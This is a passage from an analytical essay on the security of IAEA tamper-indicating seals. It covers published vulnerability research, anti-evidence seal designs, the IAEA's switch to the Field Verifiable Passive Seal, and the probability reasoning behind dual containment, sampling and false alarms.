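In his 2014 letter Johnston went further, writing that he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond security theater. He thought they could not withstand resourceful hobbyists, let alone a state with a nuclear programme. Eight years earlier he had written that seals "can be quite effective if used correctly". The two statements are consistent only if hardly anyone uses seals correctly, which is more or less what he and Warner had claimed.

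The letter responded to an article by Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, two physicists with long careers in arms control. In their published reply, they wrote that tags and seals cannot stand alone in a verification system, that guarding against spoofing by outsiders or insiders takes considerable care, and that multiple signatures make the devices more robust. They did not claim that seals were hard to beat. They agreed with Johnston that more research was important, and took their list of promising technologies from one of his papers. They added that some IAEA member states may find more complex seals hard to accept, and that the United States cannot impose higher standards on its own. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a seal that a skilled adversary can beat still adds anything to a system with other measures.

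The IAEA considers its seals effective. It quotes Joel Hoyt, who leads its project to modernise them, as calling them "a simple and effective means to meet an important verification need". In the brochure *IAEA Safeguards*, the agency describes its seals as "very efficient in deterring unauthorized access" to nuclear material and to its own equipment. It adds that checking a seal means carefully examining the enclosure as well as the seal's identity and integrity. These claims concern practicality and deterrence, which a seal could provide without detecting every attack.

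Others have made stronger claims for the seals. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International states that metal seals will reveal any evidence of tampering, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. The IAEA's article about Hoyt's project says that if a seal has not been tampered with, the inspector knows that its contents are still intact. But inspectors can observe only that they found no sign of tampering, and the dispute is about how strongly that indicates that none occurred.

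### Has a state ever defeated an IAEA seal in secret?

There is no widely known public case of a state covertly defeating an IAEA seal. Such a case would be better evidence that seals fail in use than any number of bench tests. Johnston would have had every reason to cite one, but he mentions none in the security-theater paper or in his 2014 letter.

States have broken their safeguards agreements. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, the IAEA's board passed a resolution in September 2003 after findings of extensive violations by Iran, which was not the first state to commit them. The investigation that followed was still going on twelve years later. Violations can therefore be discovered, but working out what a state did may take many years, and it would be especially hard to establish that someone had opened and reclosed a seal without leaving visible traces.

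The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no state has defeated a safeguards seal in use, because a defeat is by definition something the inspectors did not detect. It could become public only in some other way, such as through a defector, an intelligence service or a later measurement that found material missing. If each defeat had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, a single defeat would stay secret with a probability of 80%, so the lack of a known case would be little evidence against it. Ten separate defeats would all stay secret with a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the lack of a known case would be fairly good evidence against frequent tampering. But if only one defeat in fifty became public, all ten would stay secret with a probability of 82%, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

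Botched attempts ought to leave more traces than successful ones, but they may look like accidents, and the IAEA keeps most of its inspection findings confidential.

The lack of known defeats in use does not show that the seals are strong either. Most governments have probably never wanted to divert material, and some may have held back because they thought, rightly or wrongly, that the seals might reveal a diversion. A government that did want a bomb may have found it easier to build a plant the inspectors did not know about than to take material from a store whose contents they had already measured. In that case nobody tested the seals, and they would have a clean record even if they were easy to open.

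## Why are seals defeated, and can better design prevent it?

Johnston's team came to believe that all conventional seals share a basic flaw. Detecting an opening is fairly easy, since a wire breaks or a film tears. But no inspector is there when it happens, so the seal has to store the "alarm condition" until someone comes to look, as Johnston and colleagues explained in 2005. Until then, the person who opened the seal can repair the damage, hide it, or replace the seal with a copy.

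Unlike a lock, which either stops an intruder or doesn't, a seal can respond perfectly when it is opened and still fail a month later, because the intruder can hide the evidence before anyone inspects it.

### What attackers exploit

In 2000 Johnston and Garcia published a catalogue of more than 105 general ways to attack seals. Johnston and Warner cite examples from it that exploit the seal's body, its identity, its records and reader, or the people who handle it.

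In an attack on a seal's body, the attacker opens the seal without leaving a mark, or repairs the mark afterwards. In an attack on its identity, the attacker replaces the seal with a counterfeit, a duplicate from the same factory, or even a different kind of seal with the right serial number. Johnston and Warner say that counterfeiting is usually easier than manufacturers claim, because the copy only has to look like the original, and perhaps appear to work like it.

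Electronic tags have not solved this problem. The team counterfeited radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags and contact memory buttons, which are small memory chips that a reader has to touch. It also moved them between containers and fooled their readers without copying the tags. These products are designed for counting stock, not for resisting deliberate deception. Johnston and colleagues worried that nuclear programmes were adopting memory buttons for inventory and later describing them as surveillance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) goes further and claims that adding either technology to a seal makes the seal less secure.

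An attacker can defeat a sound seal through its records or its reader. Someone who can alter the agency's record of a serial number can make it match a counterfeit seal. With an electronic seal, an attacker can also tamper with the reader, take over its display, intercept the signal between seal and reader, or interfere with the power supply or clock. Each added component is another possible target, which helps explain why electronic seals did no better in the team's tests.

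The people who install and inspect seals are often the easiest target. Johnston and Warner write that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people rather than hardware. An honest installer or inspector who doesn't know what to look for can be just as useful to an attacker as a corrupt one.

A stronger seal body does not protect against a forged record or a careless inspector, which is why Johnston and Warner hold that a seal is no better than its use protocol. Users can therefore improve security without inventing anything. In *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), Johnston, Warner and colleagues estimate that 60% of their attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, and that another 27% have feasible ones that are harder or more expensive. The remaining 13% or so have no feasible countermeasure on offer.

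Most of the simple remedies change how people install and inspect the seal. Inspectors need to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they use, handle many examples of attacked seals, and practise. The team found many users unwilling or unable to pay for this training. It reported no detection rates for inspectors trained this way, so the training's benefit is unknown.

A protocol should also cover when to retire a design. White, Parada and colleagues point out in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (2024) that the longer a design stays in use, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness he has found in it.

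### Storing a secret instead of an alarm

Johnston proposed a remedy, the *anti-evidence seal*, which stores a secret showing that it has not been opened and erases the secret when someone opens it. To hide the opening, an intruder would have to restore the erased secret, which he never knew, rather than suppress an alarm.

The team's best-documented example is the Time Trap, a battery-powered prototype that goes inside the container. It works in four steps:

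1. When the user presses the start button, the seal picks a secret key between 1 and 65,535, based on the exact microsecond of the press. The inspectorate has to know the key too.
2. Every minute, the seal combines the key with the time to compute a two-letter code. It uses a *hash function*, a calculation that is very hard to run backwards. The screen stays blank.
3. When a light sensor detects that the container is open, the seal erases the key within microseconds and parts of the hash function within milliseconds. The screen then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
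4. The inspector opens the container and reads the screen. If it shows the present time and the correct code for it, the seal has detected no earlier opening.

Suppose an intruder opens the container on day 50 and an inspector is due on day 300. The seal's screen freezes when the container is opened, showing a code that is correct only for that minute. The intruder can build an identical seal from about $8 worth of parts, and the copy can show the right time on day 300. But copying the hardware doesn't give him the key, which he needs to compute the correct code for day 300.

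He can still guess the code, but a single blind guess has only a 0.6% chance of being right, because each letter comes from a set of 13 and there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible codes. The code he saw on day 50 helps only a little. If he knows the hash function, he can rule out most of the 65,535 keys, but about 388 (65,535 ÷ 169) would have produced the same code. The screen's staying blank until the end is important because a second code from the same key would cut the 388 to two or three.

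Designers can easily make a correct guess less likely. Another of the team's prototypes speaks a secret phrase when it receives the right password. In one version, the phrase is three foods out of a possible 256, so the chance of guessing all three in order is about one in 17 million.

The Time Trap also shows whether the inspector did the inspection. If headquarters does not tell her the correct code in advance, she must open the container and read the screen to report it. She can send the code over an unsecured telephone line because an eavesdropper learns nothing he can use later.

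### What remains difficult

By 2010 Johnston and Warner had devised more than 20 anti-evidence seals. They also published a list of the seals' problems, some of which are serious for nuclear inspection.

The first difficulty is keeping the key secret. The key for a seal on a lorry's cargo has to stay secret only for the journey, but a safeguards seal may be in place for years. The inspectorate would have to guard the keys to thousands of seals throughout that time, and a spy who copied the list could make counterfeits that pass inspection. The seal must also erase its key completely before an intruder can read it. Chips authenticated by a stored key raise the same difficulty.

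The seal erases the key only if its sensors detect the intrusion. If an intruder gets past them, the key remains, so the inspector later reads a correct code and wrongly concludes that there was no intrusion. The Time Trap can take up to 14 additional sensors, such as ones for movement, magnetic fields or body heat, and it checks them in an unpredictable order. Johnston and Warner still count which sensors to use, and how many, among the open questions.

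Some attacks on electronic seals involve removing or draining the battery, so the Time Trap erases its key when the voltage falls too low. A battery that runs down on its own has the same effect, and Johnston and colleagues concede that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish an attack from a run-down battery. If one seal in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, the 24,000 seals that the IAEA verified in 2025 would produce 24 false alarms a year, each of which might look like tampering by a state.

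The first complaint Johnston and Warner list is that "Nobody is interested in better seals." Price alone can't explain this, because the parts were cheap. They add that anti-evidence seals require more work than most users now put in, and they acknowledge that their own prototypes may not be the best way to apply the idea.

### The "all OK" signal

An intruder can defeat an ordinary real-time alarm by blocking its signal, because the guards take silence to mean that all is well. Johnston and colleagues reverse this in a method they call the Town Crier. The monitor sends a short "all OK" signal at intervals until it detects an intrusion. The signal changes each time in a way that only the monitor and its owners can predict, so an intruder cannot record one signal and replay it. If he blocks the channel, the owners stop receiving the signal, just as they would if the monitor had detected him.

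A few bits a minute are enough, which saves power and makes the signal easy to send from a moving vehicle. The team built a rudimentary version and tried it briefly on cargo in a truck.

The IAEA has no guards to send when a seal's signal stops, though it might still benefit from learning within minutes, rather than months, that the seal was opened. The larger problem would be that the host state controls the site's electricity and communications. It could arrange several innocent-looking power cuts until the agency stopped treating a lost signal as suspicious.

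### When the host's staff handle the seal

In treaty inspections, the person who closes a seal may work for the state under suspicion. Johnston and colleagues knew of few if any seals whose designers had allowed for a dishonest installer. They think anti-evidence seals would largely solve the problem, because a substitute seal would not contain the right secret. They also recommend surprise checks and letting inspectors keep the used parts.

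Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel shows why inspectors might want the host State to apply and remove seals for them. One plant will put the fuel into disposal canisters, which will travel to the repository in transport casks. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, someone would have to seal a cask at the plant and remove the seal at the repository about once a day for several decades. Thirty years of daily shipments would be nearly 11,000 casks. Inspectors cannot measure a canister's contents again once it is underground, so an undetected swap on the way would be very hard to correct.

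At the time of the report, the IAEA allowed a site's operators to apply seals or remove them, but not both. An inspector would therefore have to be present continuously at one or both ends of the route. Sandia's researchers hoped for a seal that operators could apply, check and remove by themselves, with the agency's approval, which would save inspectors' time at other sites too.

Walford, Sonnier and colleagues (1990) give a good reason for the rule in *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators*. They considered an electronic seal that records when someone opens and closes it. If an inspector closes the seal and the operator opens it when the cask arrives, the inspector can check the log later. But a correct log doesn't prove that the operator opened the right cask, because the operator might show a decoy to the camera while opening the real cask elsewhere.

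Walford and colleagues therefore wanted either a link between seal and camera that would work only for a seal in the camera's view, or a separate identifier fixed to the cask. They also wanted the opened cask kept under watch until an inspector had checked it. When the operator applies the seal, an inspector must confirm that it is on correctly before anyone removes it. In both cases, an inspector sees the seal in place at one end of the journey. If operators did every step themselves, they would have handled all the evidence.

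The decoy is also a problem for anti-evidence seals, because a correct code shows only that nobody opened the space the seal was monitoring. Sandia researchers Smartt, Finch and Haddal later warned, in *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks*, that seals on the outside of existing casks might not show whether a cask is still intact, and proposed building seals into new ones.

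### Features that are hard to copy

An anti-evidence seal stops a forger by keeping a secret from him. Other designs let him see the identifier but make it very hard to reproduce. The random markings inside the IAEA's metal seal are a simple example. Washington State University's *New technology safeguards radioactive weapons and waste* describes a more elaborate design by Hergen Eilers, who embeds nanoparticles in a polymer. The particles scatter laser light differently depending on their positions, and an optical plate turns the scattered light into a unique pattern that an inspector can check by eye. This identifier needs no secret or battery in the seal, but it makes counterfeiting harder only if the inspector's check can distinguish a good imitation from the original.

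Cryptography can also tie a seal to its container. According to CBRNE Central, Sandia's patented SecuritySeal lets a verifier authenticate both the seal and the object it is attached to. This should make it harder to counterfeit a seal or move it to another container, but physical protection is still necessary. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that seals and standard encryption together do not protect monitoring data well enough when a state can attack the equipment itself. They propose a cipher that would keep data secure until a break-in, even an undetected one, and offer good but weaker protection afterwards.

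Designers have tried making the seal's body from materials that are difficult to repair. *Ceramic Seal* (Smartt, Romero and colleagues, 2016) describes a loop seal with a brittle body and electronics that monitor whether the body is whole. Sandia's more recent Puck instead makes damage easy to see, which is meant to make inspections quicker and less subjective (Rappe, 2024, *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances*).

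The Puck is a transparent disc about 3 cm across. It contains chopped, coloured beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that turns dark brown when it meets oxygen. If someone drills into the case or pulls out the wire, air gets in and the contents irreversibly turn black. The arrangement of the pieces differs from one Puck to the next and serves as the identifier. In Johnston's terms, the Puck is still a conventional seal that stores an alarm, but the alarm is hard to erase. Anyone can see the pattern through the case, so a forger would know exactly what to copy.

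White and colleagues tested how well the Puck survives ordinary conditions. It withstood a three-metre drop and a force of 350 pounds. Of 83 Pucks, one darkened without tampering when it left the oxygen-free box where it was made, and four more darkened when the team inserted the wire. Ageing was a worse problem. After three or four months at room temperature, Pucks with openings for a wire could be dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. The team compared 17 design variations, but none solved this. Only Pucks without the rubbery plugs that admit the wire didn't darken with age, and those can't serve as loop seals. The IAEA had asked for a seal that could last up to three years at temperatures from −50 to +150 °C.

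By then the agency had developed a different replacement for its metal seal. In 2026 Sandia National Laboratories was offering the colour-changing material to industry, and its *Tamper Indicating Material* (2026) mentions medicines, drug testing and voting machines as possible uses.

There appears to be no public test of these newer designs by independent attackers. Sandia's researchers drilled into Pucks and pulled out their wires, confirming that crude damage shows, but a skilled adversary would try to keep the air out or forge the whole seal. Johnston and colleagues rated the Time Trap's security "high" compared with conventional seals, but called the rating speculation because none of their prototypes was fully developed and a seal's weaknesses depend on the exact details of its design and use.

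## How did the IAEA replace its seals, and how long did it take?

The IAEA began replacing its metal seal in 2022, more than fifty years after introducing it. The agency developed the new seal, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), in twelve months, but was still phasing it in three years later. It attributes the change mainly to the labour and delay the old seal involved. It also calls the new seal more secure, but does not say that anyone had defeated the old one.

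### The seals in use before 2022

The metal seal dates from the IAEA's early inspections. A photograph in Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, an article in the agency's magazine, shows an inspector sealing a valve at West Valley, New York, in August 1967, during the agency's first inspection of the processing of spent fuel from a power reactor. The agency kept the metal seal when it adopted the COBRA, a passive fibre-optic seal, and VACOSS, an electronic seal that it later replaced with the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS).

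Price probably helps explain why none of these replaced the metal seal. Researchers at Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that the materials for a metal seal cost perhaps a dollar, while a COBRA costs about $100 and an electronic seal can cost a few thousand. They said the IAEA used about 18,000 seals a year, which would cost about $18,000 for metal seals or $1.8 million for COBRAs. The real gap would be smaller, because an inspector has to cut off a metal seal to verify it but can photograph a COBRA in place, so the agency would need fewer COBRAs.

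Inspectors could therefore verify one kind of passive seal on site long before 2022, but not the ordinary seal that the agency used by the thousand.

### What was wrong with the metal seal

The dollar's worth of copper and brass was a small part of the metal seal's cost. Heidi Smartt, one of the Sandia researchers, said that examining the returned seals took about two IAEA staff. If nearly all of the roughly 17,000 passive seals the agency verified in 2021 were metal seals, each of the two would have had to examine about 40 every working day, or one every 12 minutes. At an assumed $150,000 a year per employee, examining each seal cost about $18.

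Smartt also called the examination "relatively subjective". Staff touch the seal and look for anything about its appearance that worries them. This is a security problem because two examiners might judge the same scratch differently. Slides from 2024 by the Sandia team describe the metal seal as dated technology that takes a lot of resources, and mention an IAEA call to replace it.

The agency's staff gave similar reasons when they demonstrated the new seal in September 2022. Joel Hoyt, who managed the project, said it was meant to streamline verification and reporting, according to the IAEA. His colleague Nicolette Seyffert mentioned faster results and less administration. Hoyt also called the new seal more secure, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency wanted a replacement with better tamper indication and better unique identifiers.

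Neither the agency nor the Sandia researchers cite a demonstrated defeat or the work of Johnston's team as a reason for the change. That work may still have had some influence. The IAEA had used the team as consultants, and would have had good reason not to advertise a weakness in a seal that was still on thousands of containers. But this is a guess, and the staff costs and delays would have been reason enough to want a new seal.

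The agency replaced its electronic seal, EOSS, at about the same time, also because of cost. In 2022 it authorised a successor, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), which would cost less over its lifetime, according to *Nuclear Verification*, the chapter on inspections in the IAEA's annual report for that year.

### How the Field Verifiable Passive Seal works

The FVPS is about the size of a coin and consists of aluminium and polycarbonate. It has no battery, and inspectors need no tools to apply it. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, which serve the same purpose as the markings inside the metal seal. The main difference is in how inspectors read them:

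1. The inspector attaches the seal and enters its location into a handheld reader, which has its own software and a special lens and light.
2. The inspector takes three reference photographs of the seal with the reader. The agency's headquarters receives the photographs and the details of the site.
3. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again with the reader and compares the new pictures with the reference photographs.
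4. The reader automatically records where and when the seal was attached and checked, and by whom. Inspectors used to keep track of this by hand.

Inspectors get a result before they leave. If a seal fails the check, they can question the operator and look around the room at once, instead of finding out after the seal has been sent to Vienna. The photographs also make it harder for an inspector who never went near a seal to claim to have checked it.

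The agency says that nobody can replicate the etched patterns without detection. That depends on the device that reads the seal as well as the etching, because a counterfeit has to match only the detail that the photographs capture, and the lens may not resolve a very fine pattern. The agency's descriptions of the seal do not give error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the check would accept a good copy or reject an untouched seal.

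The new procedure also changes what the agency has to trust. Specialists in Vienna used to examine each metal seal after it left the host state. With the FVPS, inspectors can make the decisive comparison on the host's premises, using a reader and stored photographs. Someone who altered either of them might get a counterfeit accepted. Sending the reference photographs to headquarters when the seal is attached reduces this risk, provided the agency later compares against its own copy. Inspectors could also believe the reader and overlook visible damage, a danger Johnston saw with electronic seals.

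### How the agency approves a new seal

The IAEA published its requirements for a new passive loop seal, which allowed outside laboratories to work on the problem. According to the Sandia slides, the agency wanted a unique identifier that is hard to counterfeit, signs of tampering that are hard to repair, and quick installation and inspection. Sandia's team based its colour-changing seal on these requirements, although it stressed that the IAEA was not its customer. The agency chose a design from its own internal project instead.

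According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency's ordinary budget pays for inspections, but developing new equipment depends heavily on voluntary contributions. The document lists support programmes run by 23 states and the European Commission. One member state, which the agency does not name, gave considerable financial and technological help for the FVPS.

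Many of the donors have nuclear plants under safeguards, so they help pay for seals meant to detect their own cheating, and some may learn a good deal about how the seals work. The agency has to assume that a host state knows its seals' designs anyway, so the more practical problem is probably that it can know a seal is out of date and still have to wait until a government is willing to pay for the next one.

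Once it had support, the agency went from concept to authorised seal in twelve months. In that time, IAEA staff built prototypes and assessed thousands of variations, destroying some in the process. Wagman adds that the prototypes were tested in field conditions and extreme situations. In 2022 the agency also had to connect the seal and reader to its other safeguards systems.

The last step before regular use is authorisation, which the IAEA may grant for one kind of site, or even one building, well before others. Two other pieces of equipment are examples. One is a floating robot that checks spent fuel under water by the faint light the fuel gives off. The agency had tested it and used it in one state by the end of 2022. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency authorised the robot for fuel in interim underwater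 stores in the year to June 2025. The other is image-recognition software for reviewing camera footage, which the agency had authorised at seven facilities in Canada but only validated at one in Japan.

These cases do not show which steps the IAEA must complete before it authorises a seal, including whether independent testers have to attack it first. The IAEA mentions destructive testing in its descriptions of the FVPS, but no outside vulnerability assessment. It may well have commissioned one and kept it confidential, since a detailed report would help an attacker.

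To get around that difficulty, Johnston and Garcia suggest that assessors publish a summary without the sensitive details, so that others can judge how thorough the work was. They also consider it essential to report who the testers were, whether they had a conflict of interest, how many attacks they devised and how many they practised to perfection. A seal's owner could release much of this without explaining a single attack, and until the IAEA does so for the FVPS, outsiders have to take its security largely on trust.

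### Old and new seals side by side

In 2022 the IAEA had made only a small number of the new seals, for pilot use, and planned to expand their use in 2023. By the middle of 2025 the FVPS was still gradually replacing the metal seal, according to the IAEA, which gave no numbers. The agency was introducing other equipment over the same period:

| Older method | Newer method | Start | Reason the IAEA gives | Latest reported position |
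|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal seal | FVPS | Pilot use in 2022 | Verification on site, with fewer seals to return to Vienna | Gradual replacement, mid-2025 |
| EOSS | AUAS | Authorised in 2022, with replacement due to start in 2023 | Lower cost over the seal's lifetime | In eight facilities in four states, mid-2025 |
| A seal on each cask in a store | Laser curtain, which detects entry into a whole area | First used in 2022 | Efficiency | In five facilities in four states, end of 2024 |

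Slow replacement is normal for this kind of equipment. At the end of 2022 the agency had 1,414 cameras at 238 facilities and had moved more than 90% of its surveillance systems to the latest generation. Two and a half years later it had only "almost completed" the change, even though it already had the new cameras and knew how to install them.

Metal seals should in principle be easier to phase out, because inspectors destroy each seal when they verify it and have to attach a new one anyway. If inspectors visit a container every few months or years, they could replace nearly all the metal seals within a few years without extra trips. They would need enough new seals, enough readers and the training to use them, and a shortage of any of these could be delaying the change.

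Until the last metal seal is out of use, the agency has to run two systems and doesn't get the full saving. Staff in Vienna still have to examine the metal seals that come back, a laboratory there screens returned seals for radiation, and inspectors have to know both procedures.

Mixed use also lets a state with two similar containers, one under each kind of seal, open the one whose seal it finds easier to defeat. The order in which containers get the new seal therefore matters. In its annual report, the IAEA singled out seals in hard-to-reach places, where on-site verification presumably saves inspectors the most trouble. A plan based purely on security might start with the most sensitive material instead, though that material will sometimes be in hard-to-reach places too.

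Despite the FVPS and AUAS, the IAEA was still asking for outside help in January 2026 to develop containment systems with "improved security and efficiency". It also wanted to get better at detecting breaches of its unattended equipment and evaluating that equipment's vulnerabilities, especially to new technology. Neither request was among its 17 top priorities.

### Why did it take 27 years?

Johnston's team published its low-tech defeats of passive seals, some of them in nuclear use, in 1995. The metal seal's successor entered pilot use about 27 years later. This gap does not establish that the IAEA ignored a known weakness, because the public results do not show how the metal seal performed, and the agency may have relied on other measures to make up for the seal's weaknesses.

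While the basic metal seal remained in service, the agency changed the equipment around it far more than the seal itself. It went from VACOSS to EOSS and then to AUAS, and modernised its cameras. It also had the Argonne team train some of its inspectors.

Engineering alone cannot explain the delay, since the agency developed the FVPS in only a year. A seal with etched metal and a camera might have been harder to build in 1995, when digital cameras were poor and expensive, but not in 2015. That year of development excludes some earlier work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency had been looking for an alternative "for some time", and the Sandia team had been working on its own alternative for several years. The rest of the delay probably had more to do with money and priorities, and with the existing seal, which cost a dollar and had no publicly known failure in use.

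Replacing a seal is a slow way to respond to a vulnerability. An organisation could adopt most of the simple remedies that Johnston's team proposed without waiting for a new design. Johnston and Garcia give several reasons why organisations often don't, but they are writing about security programmes in general and do not say which reasons apply to the IAEA.

Assessors often first see a seal when its design is final and the factory is already making it, which is usually too late to correct a flaw. Johnston and Garcia would rather test a seal repeatedly during its design. The assessors would then be part of the design team instead of its opponents, and people would be more likely to listen to them. Assessors also have too few samples, which limits what they can find. The IAEA avoided both problems with the FVPS to the extent that its staff destroyed many samples while they could still change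 the design. It is less certain that they attacked the seal as a determined adversary would.

Managers may also treat the assessors as the problem, which Johnston and Garcia call the "Shoot the Messenger Syndrome". Some assessors can damage their careers by reporting serious flaws in a programme. Others work for the manufacturer or have promoted the product, and tend to find few vulnerabilities. Even managers who accept the findings may hesitate to act, because adopting a remedy can look like admitting past negligence.

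Some managers are less hostile but equally unhelpful. When shown a serious vulnerability, they are alarmed and ask whether there is a simple countermeasure. There usually is, but once they hear this they relax and never implement it. Unless an incident occurs, their inaction has no visible consequences. Johnston and Garcia point out that security counts as successful when nothing happens, which makes it hard to show the value of any improvement. Large, old organisations also tend to concentrate on satisfying auditors and formal rules, so a programme can pass every audit even though its seals are still easy to defeat.

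A change to a seal or its protocol can introduce vulnerabilities that the original assessors could not foresee. Johnston and Garcia therefore recommend a new assessment after each change, though they say organisations rarely carry one out. The switch to the FVPS changed the seal, the reader, the records and the place of inspection all at once, so even a full assessment of the metal seal would reveal little about how well the FVPS resists attack.

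## How do inspectors combine measures when no seal is certain?

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to complement *material accountancy*, which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* treats as the fundamental measure. In material accountancy, inspectors compare the state's declarations with the site's own records, count the items and measure some of them.

A state that removes material therefore has to get past several measures. The glossary lists ways it might try, which include tampering with a seal or camera, falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Different measures can detect different methods. A radiation measurement can expose a dummy behind a seal that looks intact. If inspectors visit two sites at once, the state cannot show them the same material twice. A camera may record someone moving a cask on a day when the records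 show no movement.

### Sampling and surprise

Inspectors seldom measure every container, so their chance of catching a diversion depends on two probabilities. The *selection probability* is the chance that they pick at least one container with material missing. The *identification probability* is the chance that their measurement then reveals the loss.

Suppose a store holds 100 containers and the state has emptied five. Inspectors who choose at random have to measure five containers for at least a 20% chance of picking an emptied one, 13 for a 50% chance and 37 for a 90% chance. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for these three probabilities, which it calls low, medium and high. The calculation fails if the state can guess which containers the inspectors will choose.

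If opening a cask and removing the fuel takes a day, an inspector who visits on 12 random days a year has about a 3% chance of being there that day. A working seal preserves evidence of the opening, so the inspector can detect it on any later visit. If the state can defeat the seal, the inspector's chance of catching the diversion falls back to about 3% unless a camera or a measurement reveals the loss.

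The agency makes some of its visits hard to predict by choosing the date at random, giving less notice than usual or giving none. At plants that make reactor fuel, it combines random dates with short notice. The operator regularly files its production data in an electronic "mailbox", and inspectors later compare the data with what they find. Because the operator files the data before it knows about a visit, it cannot adjust them to match what inspectors will see. Inspectors see only some of the shipments, but the operator has to expect that any of them might be checked.

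### Two devices that should not fail together

When material is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel inside a heavy cask, the IAEA normally uses *dual containment and surveillance*. According to the 2001 edition of its glossary, this means that two devices cover every plausible way of removing the material. The devices must be functionally independent and must not share a way of failing or being tampered with. The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance.

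This is stricter than backing up a device with a similar one, which the same edition also describes. A similar backup is useful if the first device breaks down, but an adversary who has learned to deceive one camera can probably deceive a second of the same model.

The 2022 edition keeps dual measures for material that is hard to verify but no longer states explicitly that the two measures must be independent. This may be only an editorial change, since the agency sets out its approach to each state in internal documents. Independence still matters because the agency would struggle to measure this material again, so if both devices fail, little else is likely to reveal a loss.

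### What independence is worth

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state opens a container and takes material out. The seal misses the opening with probability 0.5 and a camera misses it with probability 0.2. The inspectors re-measure half the containers, and their measurement reveals a loss 80% of the time, so re-measurement catches this one with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and misses it with probability 0.6. If the three measures are independent, the probability that all of them miss is

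0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06.

Now suppose that a seal of the same type closes the camera's housing, and that anyone who can defeat the seal on the container can defeat this one too and tamper with the camera. Whenever the seal misses the opening, so does the camera. The probability that everything misses becomes

0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The risk is five times as high, even though the seal and the camera would each do as well as before in separate tests. This is the common-mode failure that the 2001 rule is meant to exclude.

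The example is realistic, since the IAEA does use passive seals to protect its cameras. Johnston and Warner regard the tamper-evident enclosures around safeguards cameras as another kind of seal. Defeating the seal is unlikely to give the state control of the camera every time, though. The 2001 glossary describes enclosures with coated surfaces, hinges that can't be reached when the enclosure is closed, and protected openings for cables, and unattended equipment also has to authenticate its data. If defeating the seal gave the state control of the camera only half the time, the camera would miss with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the overall probability of a miss would be 0.18.

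Two devices can also share a weakness outside their hardware. The same tired or bribed inspector may check both, or both may depend on electricity that the host state supplies.

### When the state has to succeed repeatedly

The more containers a state has to open, the greater its risk of detection. If inspectors detect each opening with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that they detect at least one of *k* openings is

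1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10 this is 0.97, so even weak measures would almost certainly catch the state at some point.

But suppose there is an even chance that the state has a method that always works. Then the inspectors can catch it only if it lacks the method, and the probability of catching it falls to 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 0.49. More openings would hardly help, because even after a hundred the probability could not exceed 0.5.

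An analyst could easily miss this problem in test results. In the second case, the average chance of detecting a single opening is 15%. An analyst who knew only that average and assumed independence would calculate the chance of detecting at least one of ten openings as 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80, which is far too optimistic. To estimate the chance of detection over many openings, the analyst also needs to know whether the misses come from luck or from a method that the state can repeat.

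The number of containers a state must open depends on how the material is packed. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. If each can in a store held 2 kg, the state would have to open four. If inspectors had a probability *p* = 0.3 of detecting each opening, they would catch the state with probability 0.76. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1% plutonium (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*), so less than a tonne contains 8 kg. A state might get that much from a single cask, in which case the probability of detection is only 0.3.

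### Missed tampering and false accusations

Extra measures reduce the risk of missing tampering only if inspectors respond whenever any one measure raises doubt. Under the 2001 glossary, a dual system gives an "acceptable" result only if both devices have worked properly, their data support the operator's declarations and there is no evidence of tampering. This rule also makes false alarms more common. If each device has a 5% chance of a harmless fault between visits, the chance that at least one has a fault is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

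Most alarms will be false if cheating is rare. If two of 10,000 checks involve real tampering and the false-alarm rate is 1%, inspectors will get about 100 false alarms. Even if they also catch both real cases, 98% of the alarms will be false. The agency could demand clearer evidence before raising an alarm, but then it would miss more real tampering.

Johnston and Garcia think that for most uses of seals, a false accusation is about as undesirable as failing to detect tampering. Between states, a false accusation may be worse. Cochran points out that breaking a safeguards agreement also breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a dispute over a scratched seal could become a charge of treaty violation before the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council. The accused state might then cooperate less, and inspectors need its cooperation to get into its plants. If the charge proved wrong, other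 governments would be slower to believe the next one.

A state could exploit this reluctance with repeated harmless alarms, such as seals broken by clumsy forklift drivers.

The IAEA reduces the problem by taking several steps after an alarm before it makes an accusation. The 2001 glossary gives a lost seal, or one that shows signs of tampering, as an example of a possible *anomaly*, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. Both editions add that such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material. To find out whether any is missing, the agency verifies the material itself.

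Suppose a first check gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and a separate follow-up wrongly confirms 2% of those alarms. The chance of a false accusation is then 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand. The second step also misses some real tampering. If each step detects 90% of real cases, the two together confirm only 81%.

### How much risk do safeguards tolerate?

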